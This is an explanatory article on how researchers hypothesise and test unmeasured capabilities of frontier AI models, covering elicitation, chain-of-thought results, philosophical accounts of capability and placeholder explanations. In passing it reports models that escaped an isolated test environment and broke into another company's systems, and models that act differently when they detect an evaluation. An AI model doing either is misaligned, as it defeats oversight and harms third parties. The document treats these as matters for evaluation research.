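# Unmeasured capabilities in frontier AI models: how they are hypothesised and tested

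## What an unmeasured capability is and why researchers suspect one

An unmeasured capability of an AI model is something the model can do that no test has yet shown. The subject matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Nearly all of these are large language models, programs that estimate which text is likely to follow a given text. Developers train such a model on an enormous body of text instead of programming its skills by hand, and then find out what it can do. Because people can ask it for almost anything, their knowledge of its capabilities remains incomplete. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, notes that unexpected capabilities are often discovered only after a system's release, and that current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability.

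### Models and their tests

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until the model predicts the next piece of text well across that body of material. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further, using a smaller, chosen set of examples. Prompting doesn't change the weights. The user supplies a text, called the prompt, and the model continues it. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes few-shot prompts, which contain examples of the task, from zero-shot prompts, which contain none. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.

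A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The harness is the software around the model during the test, which supplies tools and memory and sets the format of the task. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists other background conditions that are part of any result, including the settings that control the model's output and the budget of text or queries. A score therefore describes a model together with its set-up, and changing the set-up can change the score substantially even when the weights stay the same.

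### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a model as capable of a task if it would usually succeed when it tried, barring unfavourable background conditions. Philosophers have written about what "trying" means for software. The paper distinguishes capabilities from propensities, which are behavioural tendencies. For example, a model may be able to teach someone to develop a bioweapon but decline to do so.

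The distinction matters for testing because a model that refuses a task and a model that cannot do it can both score zero. Tendencies subtler than refusal also affect scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks but is biased by gender or age. Its assignments are optimal unless those factors are present, when they become bad. In the paper's experiments, systems with similar capabilities performed differently in ways that were predictable from their propensities.

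Propensities need a different kind of scale from abilities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a procedure in which testers instruct a model to show more or less of a tendency, on a scale from −3 to +3, and score its responses against a lower and an upper bound for each task. The upper bound is needed because a task may require some caution but go wrong with too much. Ability needs no upper bound, since more skill at arithmetic doesn't make a model worse at arithmetic questions.

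A latent capability is an ability that a model has but does not show under the tests or prompts used so far, and elicitation is any method of getting the model to show it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing AI, lists the usual methods: prompts that encourage breaking a task into parts, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several attempts, and software that lets the model revise its work or has copies of it criticise one another. Light fine-tuning is another method, though it can be unclear whether the training revealed a skill the model already had or taught it a new one.

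The elicitation gap is the difference between the score under ordinary testing and the score under the best elicitation found. If $S(e)$ is the model's score under conditions $e$, $e_0$ the ordinary conditions, and $E$ all the conditions testers have tried, including $e_0$, then

$$\text{gap} = \max_{e \in E} S(e) - S(e_0).$$

The best score so far reflects only the methods people have tried. A new method can raise it but, sampling noise aside, nothing can lower it, so it is a lower bound on what the model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore argues that developers should publish their capability figures as lower bounds, with the elicitation conditions attached. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations of AI, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration rather than the model.

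The size of these gaps can be estimated from improvements made after initial training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed such improvements and expressed each as a compute-equivalent gain, meaning the extra training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The conversion relies on estimates rather than new experiments, and the techniques are several years old. But fine-tuning typically cost under 1% of the original training, so people other than the developer can afford to look for unmeasured capabilities.

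### The 2022 chain-of-thought results

Arithmetic word problems provide a well-documented case. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) started with standard few-shot prompting, using eight example questions that each came with only an answer. They then added a short worked solution before each answer and changed nothing else. One test question asked how many apples a cafeteria had after it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers. With the worked solutions added, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

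Kojima and colleagues removed the examples. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write. They then fed its text back to it, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get the final answer. The table gives scores from both papers on GSM8K, a benchmark of multi-step mathematical word problems.

| Model | Worked examples in the prompt | Direct answer | Steps first | Source |
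|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (text-davinci-002) | eight | 15.6% | 46.9% | Wei and colleagues |
| Codex | eight | 19.7% | 63.1% | Wei and colleagues |
| PaLM 540B | eight | 17.9% | 56.9% | Wei and colleagues |
| GPT-3 175B (text-davinci-002) | none | 10.4% | 40.7% | Kojima and colleagues |
| PaLM 540B | none | 12.5% | 43.0% | Kojima and colleagues |

On MultiArith, an easier set, the step-by-step phrase took text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7%.

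Neither team fine-tuned a model to get these gains. The zero-shot result is better evidence that the ability was already there, because the added phrase contains no arithmetic, whereas eight worked solutions could teach the method on the spot. Most of the improvement came with the written steps. For the same model, Kojima and colleagues report that eight examples with bare answers raised the GSM8K score only from 10.4% to 15.6%.

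It did not help every model or task. Small models got worse. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM fell from 4.9% to 4.1% on GSM8K, and Wei and colleagues found that such models wrote fluent but illogical steps. The phrase also did not improve results on two commonsense benchmarks.

Users had noticed something similar much earlier. According to the writer Gwern, people playing with GPT-3 and the text game AI Dungeon found in July 2020 that the model failed most simple multiplication problems but could solve them when a fictional character worked through them in dialogue. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, points out that the formal paper came 19 months after the one that introduced GPT-3, and takes the delay as a sign that nobody can reliably evaluate a model's capabilities before its release. The inference is fair, but the GPT-3 scores in the table come from a later version with additional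 fine-tuning, so they do not measure how much people had underrated the 2020 model.

Developers have since built the trick into training, and current frontier models write out a chain of thought without being asked. The second International AI Safety Report attributes a growing share of recent progress to techniques of this general kind, applied after initial training (passage reproduced by barnoldlaw, 2026, in *AI Safety*). The old phrase should add little to such a model, so any remaining gaps between its measured and actual capabilities should have other causes.

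### Grounds for suspicion

Researchers may suspect an unmeasured capability after a surprising success in ordinary use, as in 2020, or after a test reveals something it was not designed to measure. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in the summer of 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts OpenAI's disclosure that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation found a way out of their isolated environment, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into systems of another company, Hugging Face. Such an episode proves that the behaviour is possible but gives little evidence of how often it occurs, because nobody counted the attempts, and people report successes and forget failures. With milder successes, the model may also have seen the same problem during training.

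A difference in scores between two versions of one test is a stronger reason to suspect an unmeasured capability, since the model's weights are the same and the lower score evidently left something out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites 2024 work that raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times with tools, chain of thought and other techniques. But the lower score may have left out something other than a capability. Kojima and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 scored 12.7% on a set of yes-or-no questions, and 54.3% once they replaced the phrase that collects the answer with "The answer is". Guessing would score about 50%, so the higher score is hardly evidence of an ability, and the lower one probably reflects answers in a form the scoring rule could not use. A difference may also come from propensity, or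 how a model tends to behave. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can now tell an evaluation from real deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly, so scores on two versions of a test may differ only because one version looks more like a test.

Trends can also suggest capabilities beyond what anyone has tested. CSIS cites the AI Security Institute's May 2026 finding that the length of cyber tasks frontier models complete on their own has been doubling every few months. Suppose the longest task in a collection takes an expert ten hours, the best model completes it, and the doubling time is four months. The trend then predicts that models will complete forty-hour tasks eight months later, but the collection has no tasks long enough to test this. Extrapolations can be too high or too low. Results from the smallest PaLM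 model alone would have suggested that chain-of-thought prompting was slightly harmful, yet it tripled the 62-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score, from 9.6% to 29.9%. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, wrote in an early 2025 call for proposals that capability evaluations are closer to snapshots of present performance than guides to future development.

### From an observation to a number

None of these observations establishes an ability. Researchers give the suspected cause a provisional name, derive a prediction that could fail, run the test and report a number. In hindsight, the chain-of-thought work fits this order, although it was not presented as a follow-up to the 2020 experiments. The observation was that GPT-3 could multiply when a character talked through the calculation. The supposed ability can be called "multi-step reasoning". If the name is apt, written steps should help with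 multi-step problems and do little for one-step problems. Wei and colleagues found that, with written steps, LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google model, went from 7.6% to 44.9% on the multi-step part of a benchmark, but only from 73.2% to 76.2% on the one-step part, where it still had room to improve.

The team also tested two other explanations for the gain. To check whether the extra text helps only by giving the model more computation before it answers, they had it write a row of dots instead of reasoning. To check whether the worked solutions help only by calling up relevant knowledge, they put the reasoning after the answer. LaMDA scored 6.5% on GSM8K with standard prompts and 14.3% with a chain of thought, but only 6.4% with the dots and 6.1% with the reasoning after the answer. Neither explanation accounts for the gain, at least in LaMDA, which does much worse on these problems than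 the models in the table. The elicitation gap, which is the difference between the scores with and without a chain of thought, was 39.0 percentage points for PaLM 540B. The capability's name stayed provisional, since Wei and colleagues expressly leave open whether the network is "actually reasoning".

A wrong verdict at the end of this process is serious because decisions depend on it. Under what Open Philanthropy describes as if-then commitments, a developer promises to take a specific step, such as pausing the training of more powerful models or improving security, if a model crosses a capability threshold. If testing wrongly finds the capability absent, the developer doesn't take that step and releases the model with safeguards fit for a weaker one. A technique discovered later then exposes the error. *The Elicitation Game* mentions numerous cases in which people drew latent capabilities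 out of models, sometimes long after release. If the developer has released the model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot take the model back.

A false "present" result triggers an unnecessary pause or restriction. Lucky guesses can produce one, particularly on multiple-choice tests, so it helps to read the model's working as well as its answers. Wei and colleagues checked 50 correct GSM8K answers from LaMDA and found sound reasoning in all but one or two (the paper's main text and appendix give different counts). The people harmed by a false "present" are often those with a good use for the model. CSIS argues against restricting cyber-capable models too heavily, because defenders need them before attackers have them.

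It is also harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. One well-checked success can show that the ability is there, but a finding that it is absent depends on how hard the testers tried, and the Google DeepMind paper acknowledges that there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance. It proposes using the effort a motivated bad actor would put in as the standard, but doesn't specify how much effort that is.

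## What a capability claim says and how placeholder explanations guide tests

How hard testers should try depends on what they want to establish. A capable model, as defined earlier, would usually succeed if it tried. This idea goes back at least to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who applied it to people in the early twentieth century. Whether a language model tries to do anything is an open question, so the definition must be adapted before a tester can use it. Harding and Sharadin make most of the necessary changes in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*

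### The conditional analysis

Their running example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Testing him means choosing the vases, what counts as a right answer, the lighting, and how long he may look. Testing a language model involves the same choices. If the ability is adding two-digit numbers, each pair of numbers is a query and the correct sum is the standard of success. The prompt is a separate choice, because the same query can be worded in many ways.

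Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function that its weights compute. The function takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to every token that could come next. Everything else is a background condition, including the prompt, the program that cuts text into tokens, the rule for picking a token from the scores, and any content filter. They concede that this boundary is a convention. It suits testers, who vary these conditions and keep the weights fixed.

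Any account of capability must require reliability. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary model, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of producing any text at all, including a perfect law exam, but nobody would say that it can pass law exams. The account must also separate competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what the system does on a particular occasion. For example, a clumsy prompt can lower a model's score on addition problems without removing its ability to add.

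A simple definition that meets both requirements is that a model can do a task if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds. Harding and Sharadin think that most people who work with models assume something like this, but they object that even reliable success can be a coincidence. Kevin may have seen these vases before, with their labels, or he may be sorting them by condition in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the shabby ones.

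A language model's high score can reflect shortcuts or memorisation rather than the ability being tested. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues examined BERT, a Google model that scored well at deciding whether a conclusion follows from given premises. Three simple rules largely explained its score, including one that accepted any conclusion that reused enough of the premises' words. BERT did worse on examples designed to make these rules fail. Kıcıman and colleagues later found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard collection of cause-and-effect pairs, so its score there was poor evidence of causal reasoning.

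To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin bring back the "if it tried". On their definition, a model can do a task if there are background conditions in which the following holds reliably across queries: when the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at the task, the output succeeds. Call such an output an attempt. If we simplify reliability to a success rate, the definition becomes

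$$\text{able} \iff \exists B:\; P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}, B) \geq r,$$

where $B$ is a set of background conditions and $r$ is the success rate the tester demands. The right value of $r$ depends on the task. For something like hate speech, they note, a single situation in which the model produces it may be cause for concern.

A tester can check whether a model is attempting a task by changing the input. Suppose the model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". If the prompt had begun with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would still be correct, but it would stay at 57 when the numbers changed, showing that the model was repeating a number rather than adding. An attempt can pass this check and still be wrong, for example if the model's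 answers are always one too high.

In the full procedure, the tester runs many queries under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that are not attempts, and looks for conditions in which the rest reliably succeed. Suppose a model is given 100 sums. Forty of its outputs fail the check because they are refusals or evasions, and 57 of the other 60 are right. Its ordinary score is 57%, but its success rate on attempts is 95%. If instead 97 outputs had failed the check and the other three were right, the 100% success rate would be weak evidence, since a model that gets half its sums right will get three out of three one time in eight. Harding and Sharadin therefore advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of queries, and they want testers to decide on the check in advance.

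The check has limits, several of which its proposers list. It cannot distinguish between two abilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions. For translation, nearly any change to the input is relevant, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. The check can also discard poor attempts that should count as mistakes. A model with a shaky grasp of addition might answer 57 to one wording of a sum and 67 to another wording of the same sum. The check would discard both answers, though a teacher would mark the second as a mistake in addition. Discarding mistakes raises the success rate, so testers who use this procedure should also publish the ordinary score and the number of discarded outputs.

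### When the condition alters the ability

Definitions of the form "it would if it tried" have a known weakness because a test can create the property it is supposed to detect. In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin described a dead electrical wire attached to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire is dead before the device acts.

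Fine-tuning may do the same. Suppose a model fails a set of chemistry questions, then passes after a tester trains it on a thousand chemistry examples. Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned model as a new model, whose success is direct evidence only about itself. But if the fine-tuning took very little computing power compared with the original training, they count the success as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability too. They also suggest that the amount of computing power needed could measure how hard an ability is to bring out. This seems right, but they don't specify how little computing power the fine-tuning must use to count as indirect evidence.

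A prompt can act like Martin's device without changing the model's weights. If the prompt contains the grammar and dictionary of an invented language, a good model may translate the language reliably, and by the definition above it can then translate that language. Harding and Sharadin exclude prompts from which the model merely copies the answer, but here the model has to apply the rules. The ability should instead be described more exactly, as translating a language from a supplied grammar. The same applies to the abilities tested in the 2022 experiments, where the prompt included eight worked solutions.

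Safety training raises the opposite problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Harding and Sharadin argue that for most harmful tasks, this leaves the model able to do the task but less likely to try. Their evidence is that safety training is slight compared with the training before it, that a little more fine-tuning undoes it, and that adversarial prompts bypass it.

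Suppose the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt led to an attempt. Most people would say that the ability was gone, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin doubt that this claim has a definite truth value. If it does, they can borrow an amendment from Mandelkern and colleagues, who require that some action leading to success be practically available. For a language model, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that amounts to it. Under this amendment, the perfectly trained model lacks the ability. But no finite set of prompts could show that training had worked that well, so a tester who finds no attempts should hesitate to say that the ability is gone.

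Content filters are a simpler case. If a perfect filter blocks every harmful output, the model keeps its general ability, but the deployed product lacks it. Harding and Sharadin compare this to a person who cannot break a vase in thick bubble wrap but is still able to break vases. The difference matters in practice once someone obtains the weights and runs the model without the filter.

### Competence and performance

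The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction between competence and performance famous in 1965. Competence is what speakers know about their language, and performance is how they use it, including the slips they make. Chaz Firestone, a psychologist, applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Different systems work under different constraints, so identical test conditions can handicap one system but not another. Harding and Sharadin conclude that testers who want to compare what two models can do should give each model the prompt that suits it best, even if the prompts differ. Many benchmark designers would resist this, and the designers of HELM, a large evaluation framework, deliberately kept prompts the same across models.

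Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction without referring to knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A system can succeed without competence, like a student who cheats in an exam, or fail despite having it, like a student who is nervous. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers assessing language models remember the first possibility but forget the second. They call the resulting mistake auxiliary oversight, which is assuming that a failure always shows a missing competence when something incidental may have caused it.

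In one example, Hu and Frank (2024) asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also directly compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed greater sensitivity to grammar than the answers did. Answering questions about grammar takes an additional skill, which a model can lack even if it follows the grammar.

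Comparisons between language models and people can mislead when the two receive different instructions. Lakretz and colleagues found that humans beat language models at keeping subject and verb in agreement across nested clauses. Lampinen (2023) pointed out that the humans had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better.

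Obstacles can also lie inside the model. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, in which totals wrap round as hours do on a clock. At one stage the network had formed a general method for the sums but still did badly on new ones, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. Its scores recovered fully only after further training removed the memorised answers.

The danger in this reasoning is that a determined defender can blame any failure on something incidental. A dispute about analogies shows how hard it is to tell incidental failures from those that show a missing capability. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?". Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that the models' scores dropped when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence against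 a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool.

Millière and Rathkopf call a demand incidental if the cause of failure lies in parts of the system that play no role in its successes. That is hard to apply from the outside, but the excuse can be tested. A model given a tool that counts should solve the analogies, and if it doesn't, the excuse fails. A critic could still say that keeping track of positions is part of the puzzle, since people have to do it too. Millière and Rathkopf grant that people do, but say it probably hinders them less.

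Another bias is to judge nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this habit, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation. In tests of syntax, it can mean expecting near-perfect accuracy from a network while excusing the errors that people make. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a parallel from psychology. People regularly judge that two things together are more probable than one of them alone, which is impossible. Psychologists conclude that people use shortcuts in some situations, not that they are incapable of reasoning about probability.

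### Whether output can establish a competence

Others think all of this is too generous to the models. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes two extreme camps. One holds that a model that succeeds at an apparently cognitive task must have the corresponding cognitive capacity, while the other holds that no amount of success is enough, because the way a language model gets its answers is incompatible with real cognition.

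In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) make the sceptical case using a model called Centaur. Its developers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million decisions by people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices across many kinds of task, and its developers present it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring that a model shares people's mechanisms because it matches their behaviour. Centaur was trained to match human choices, so a match is expected, and many different internal arrangements could produce it. The paper also examines one well-known experiment, the two-step task, in detail. Language models without Centaur's fine-tuning fitted the human data about as well when given information about the task's structure, and some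 of the differences were not statistically significant.

This is a good argument against the claim that Centaur works the way people do. It doesn't count against the claim that Centaur can predict people's choices, which Da Pelo and colleagues accept. Most capability claims in safety testing are of this second, more modest kind. Someone who worries that a model can break into a computer network doesn't need to show that it thinks like a human hacker. Millière and Rathkopf would add that insisting on a human method is a bias, which they call mechanistic chauvinism. A network can add if it has a general procedure for addition, even one very unlike those people use.

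The method a system uses does affect how far its success generalises. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a table of 8,100 stored answers would get every sum right. Millière and Rathkopf say that a system relying on such a table is not competent at addition, because it cannot handle new cases. Harding and Sharadin say that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase in existence, it would be fair to say he could detect forgeries. The two positions are compatible if the claim states its range, since the table can add two-digit numbers but lacks the general ability to add. The sceptics are right that a high score on a fixed set of questions does not settle whether a system has the wider ability, and that evidence from inside the network can help to settle it. But a tester can also reduce the uncertainty without looking inside the network, by asking new questions that a system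 relying on memorised answers or a shortcut would get wrong.

Yetman warns against treating success as a simple measure of competence. In Yetman's example, someone who uses a map of Toronto with the compass reversed will consistently get lost, but they still have a map. Consistent errors, such as sums that are always one too high, can be evidence that a system holds the relevant information but uses it wrongly.

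### Why a success proves more than a failure

The difference between success and failure follows from the definition. A model has the ability if *some* set of background conditions exists in which its attempts reliably succeed. To show that, a tester needs to find one. A model lacks the ability only if

$$\forall B:\; P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}, B) < r,$$

that is, if its attempts fall short in *every* set of conditions. Testers can only ever try some of them. A failure therefore shows that these conditions did not bring the ability out, and the next prompt or tool might.

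One right answer is seldom enough to show a capability, because the model may have been lucky. A model that guesses at ten yes-or-no questions will get eight or more right about 5.5% of the time. A tester who tries twenty prompts and keeps the best has roughly a two-in-three chance of seeing such a score at least once, if the guesses are independent from prompt to prompt. The definition calls for this search for good conditions, but the search produces false positives. The tester can check for them by running the best prompt on new questions. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for a long and intricate output, such as a working program of several hundred lines that appears nowhere in the training data. Even then, a single success shows that the model can sometimes do the task, but not how often.

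Grzankowski and colleagues describe the usual argument for concluding from a failure that a model lacks a capacity. A model with the capacity should do well on every task for which that capacity is enough, so failing one of these tasks should make us less confident that the model has it. They accept this reasoning, but only if no equally good explanation of the failure is available. For example, many models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". The tokenizer may split the word into chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", in which case the model has no direct access to the letters, and the mistake is little evidence about its ability to count. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) makes the same point for developers who want to repair weaknesses. A single failed item may come from ambiguous wording or from software that misreads the answer, so developers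 should look for failures that recur across similar items before calling anything a weakness.

How much a failure should count depends on how reliably the test detects the ability in models that have it. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and the test never gives a false positive. If the test detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it, a failure lowers the probability from one half to one sixth. If the test detects it in only 20% of them, the probability falls only to four ninths. For most tests, nobody knows this detection rate. One way to estimate it is to deliberately hide a skill in a model and then test for that skill.

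### Names for unknown causes

A placeholder explanation is a provisional name for an unknown cause of observed behaviour. For example, when a model reliably succeeds at something and nobody knows how, researchers need a name for the cause while they look for it. They use the placeholder until they identify the cause or drop the name.

Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673) contains the classic warning about such names. At the end of the play, a candidate for a medical degree has to explain why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that it contains a dormitive virtue, and the examiners are delighted. But "dormitive virtue" just means "power to cause sleep", so the answer repeats the question in Latin. Saying that a model solves logic puzzles because it has a logical reasoning capability is circular in the same way.

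The candidate does make a small claim, that the cause is in the opium rather than in the patient's expectations or the hour of the night. A doctor could check this by giving some patients an inert pill. But he doesn't suggest what else the dormitive virtue should do.

Psychologists needed a more exact way to talk about this because their theories were full of unobserved things, such as drives and habits. Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl provided one in 1948, in *On a Distinction between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*. An intervening variable is shorthand for a relation between observations. If electrical resistance means only voltage divided by current, it is an intervening variable, and anyone who accepts the measurements must accept the resistance. A hypothetical construct means something more than the observations that support it. The electron, for example, is supposed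 to exist, and all the measurements could be correct even if it did not. A construct can therefore be wrong in ways that an intervening variable cannot, but it can also explain more.

Writers on AI use "capability" in both senses. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* defines a capability as a model's consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items. This is an intervening variable, which is useful for summarising scores but cannot explain them because it consists of them. Millière and Rathkopf's competence is a hypothetical construct, a computational capacity that a model may have even when its scores are poor. Problems arise when researchers measure a pattern of behaviour and report it as an underlying capacity.

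*Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) shows how easily a new term can fall between description and explanation. It proposes that evaluators of artificial systems ask about awareness instead of consciousness, where awareness means the abilities that let a system take in information, keep it and use it to pursue a goal. Meertens, Lee and Deroy want the term to explain as well as describe. But if awareness consists of these abilities, it cannot also be the reason why a system has them. The proposal avoids being an empty explanation because it also requires an evaluation of awareness to predict how well the system performs its tasks. It calls for a profile with several dimensions, since a single score would give little information about systems as different as a swarm of firefighting drones and a network that reads medical images.

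Lee Cronbach and Meehl asked for predictions in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). In their view, a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe, and at least some of the laws must involve observations. Researchers learn more about the construct by adding connections or making existing ones more exact. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and testers establish it by checking the network's predictions. A prediction may fail because the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was flawed, and researchers can't tell which from the failure alone.

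Biologists and neuroscientists usually want a more concrete description of parts and how they work together. The philosopher Carl Craver calls an incomplete description of this kind a mechanism sketch. In *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (2006), he observes that scientists often cover its gaps with filler terms, such as "encode", "process" or "represent", which name an activity without saying what happens. He doesn't object to filler terms that are acknowledged as placeholders for future work, but he considers them harmful when they make the explanation seem finished. Accounts of language models contain many such verbs. For example, "the model reasons about the problem internally" leaves out most of the parts of the mechanism.

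### The gene before DNA

One of biology's most successful placeholder explanations came from experiments with beans. Around 1900 the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen bred self-fertilising beans, so all the descendants of one bean formed what he called a pure line. Average seed weight ranged from about 0.35 grams in the lightest line to 0.64 grams in the heaviest. Seeds also varied within a line, but when he planted the heaviest and lightest seeds of a single line, their offspring had about the same average weight. Something passed from parent to offspring therefore differed between lines but was the same within each. Differences within a line came from soil, position in the pod and other circumstances, and were not inherited.

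In 1909 Johannsen gave the name "gene" to whatever in the reproductive cells determined inherited characteristics. He insisted that the word implied no hypothesis about what genes were made of, and he was wary of treating them as physical particles at all.

The name was still useful because other people could derive predictions from it. Thomas Hunt Morgan's group in New York supposed that genes sit in a row on the chromosomes, threadlike structures in the cell. If so, genes that are far apart should be separated in inheritance more often than genes that are close together, and these rates should roughly add up along the row. Alfred Sturtevant tested this on fruit flies in 1913. The genes for white eyes and vermilion eyes were separated in 29.7% of cases, and those for vermilion eyes and miniature wings in 3.0%. That predicts about 32.7% for white eyes and miniature wings, and he observed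 33.7%.

Twenty years later Theophilus Painter used a microscope to study the banded giant chromosomes in the salivary glands of flies. He located genes by looking for missing and rearranged bands, and found the genes in the same order that breeding experiments had given. In 1944 Oswald Avery and colleagues found that DNA could carry an inherited trait from one strain of bacteria to another. By then geneticists had been measuring genes for three decades without knowing what they were made of.

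### What makes a placeholder testable

"Dormitive virtue" and "gene" both named something unknown, but "gene" made further research possible, partly because it predicted things beyond the observations it was coined for. Johannsen coined it for his work on beans, and it also helped predict eye colour in flies. Similarly, a name coined for a language model's good scores on one benchmark has to predict results on tasks outside that benchmark, ideally including some failures. The contrast between LaMDA's multi-step and one-step scores in 2022 was a small test of this kind.

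Researchers could also measure the gene in a second way. Breeding ratios and microscope slides have different sources of error, so agreement between them is hard to explain unless both track something real. Harding and Sharadin call this requirement convergent validity, meaning that different ways of testing for an ability should give the same result. They pair it with divergent validity, meaning that a test should be sufficiently distinct from tests of other abilities. If researchers have already used one multiple-choice benchmark, another with similar questions is a weak second measurement, because a trick that works on one probably works on the other. A better pair would be a task score and an experiment in which researchers predict which answers will go wrong when they disable the supposed cause inside the network.

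People who use a placeholder name should say what would make them drop it. Johannsen's idea would have been in trouble if he had been able to keep shifting the average weight within a pure line by selecting heavy seeds. Eighteenth-century chemists were less strict about phlogiston, the substance that burning materials were supposed to give off. When metals turned out to gain weight as they burned, some defenders replied that phlogiston had negative weight, which kept the name in use for a while longer but left it predicting less and less. The same can happen to a claim about a model's latent ability if its defenders respond to each failed test only by saying that the testers used the wrong prompt. Such claims are especially easy to protect because a failed test is weak evidence that an ability is absent. A researcher can guard against this by stating beforehand which tools, how many attempts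 and how much fine-tuning would count as a fair trial, and by giving up the name if the ability doesn't appear.

These conditions apply to names researchers use today, such as "general capability" for whatever makes scores on different benchmarks rise together, or "invisible reasoning" for whatever lets a model solve problems without writing out steps.

### Reification

The main danger with a placeholder is reification, which means treating a name as if it were a thing someone had found. This usually happens without explicit argument. A team coins a term with caveats, later papers repeat the term without them, and after a few years people ask how much of it each model has.

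Treating a capability's name as the name of a real thing suggests that it has one cause, when it may have several. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Zhong and colleagues on small networks that had fully mastered modular addition, or clock arithmetic. Some of these networks contained more than one method for the same sums, running in parallel and possibly interfering with each other. If this happens in a tiny network, a frontier model's "reasoning" could well be a collection of methods that have little in common. A test that showed one of them would then provide no evidence about the others. Geneticists similarly had to split up the concept of the gene. They had used one word for the stretch of DNA that works as a unit, the smallest stretch that can mutate and the smallest that can be exchanged, but in the 1950s Seymour Benzer found that the first is much longer than the other two.

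Names for capabilities also carry meanings from ordinary language. Words like "reasoning", "planning" and "deception" make readers picture a person doing these things, and readers use that picture to fill gaps in the evidence, which is another case of the ascription fallacy. A plain description of the measured behaviour is less likely to mislead. For example, a team might report that a model solves three-step arithmetic problems without written work in 40% of cases. Readers then know what was found and can ask about four-step problems. If the team reports instead that the model has hidden reasoning, readers may assume that it can also plan in secret, which is a separate claim and needs its own test.

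## Inference from patterns in benchmark scores

"General capability" is a placeholder name for an ability, but it is based on much more data than most such names, which come from a few experiments. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even ones that look unrelated. If this pattern is regular enough, researchers can use it to estimate a model's score on a benchmark it has not been run on.

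The mathematics comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different exams. Item response theory gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$. In its simplest form, the probability of success depends only on the difference between them:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

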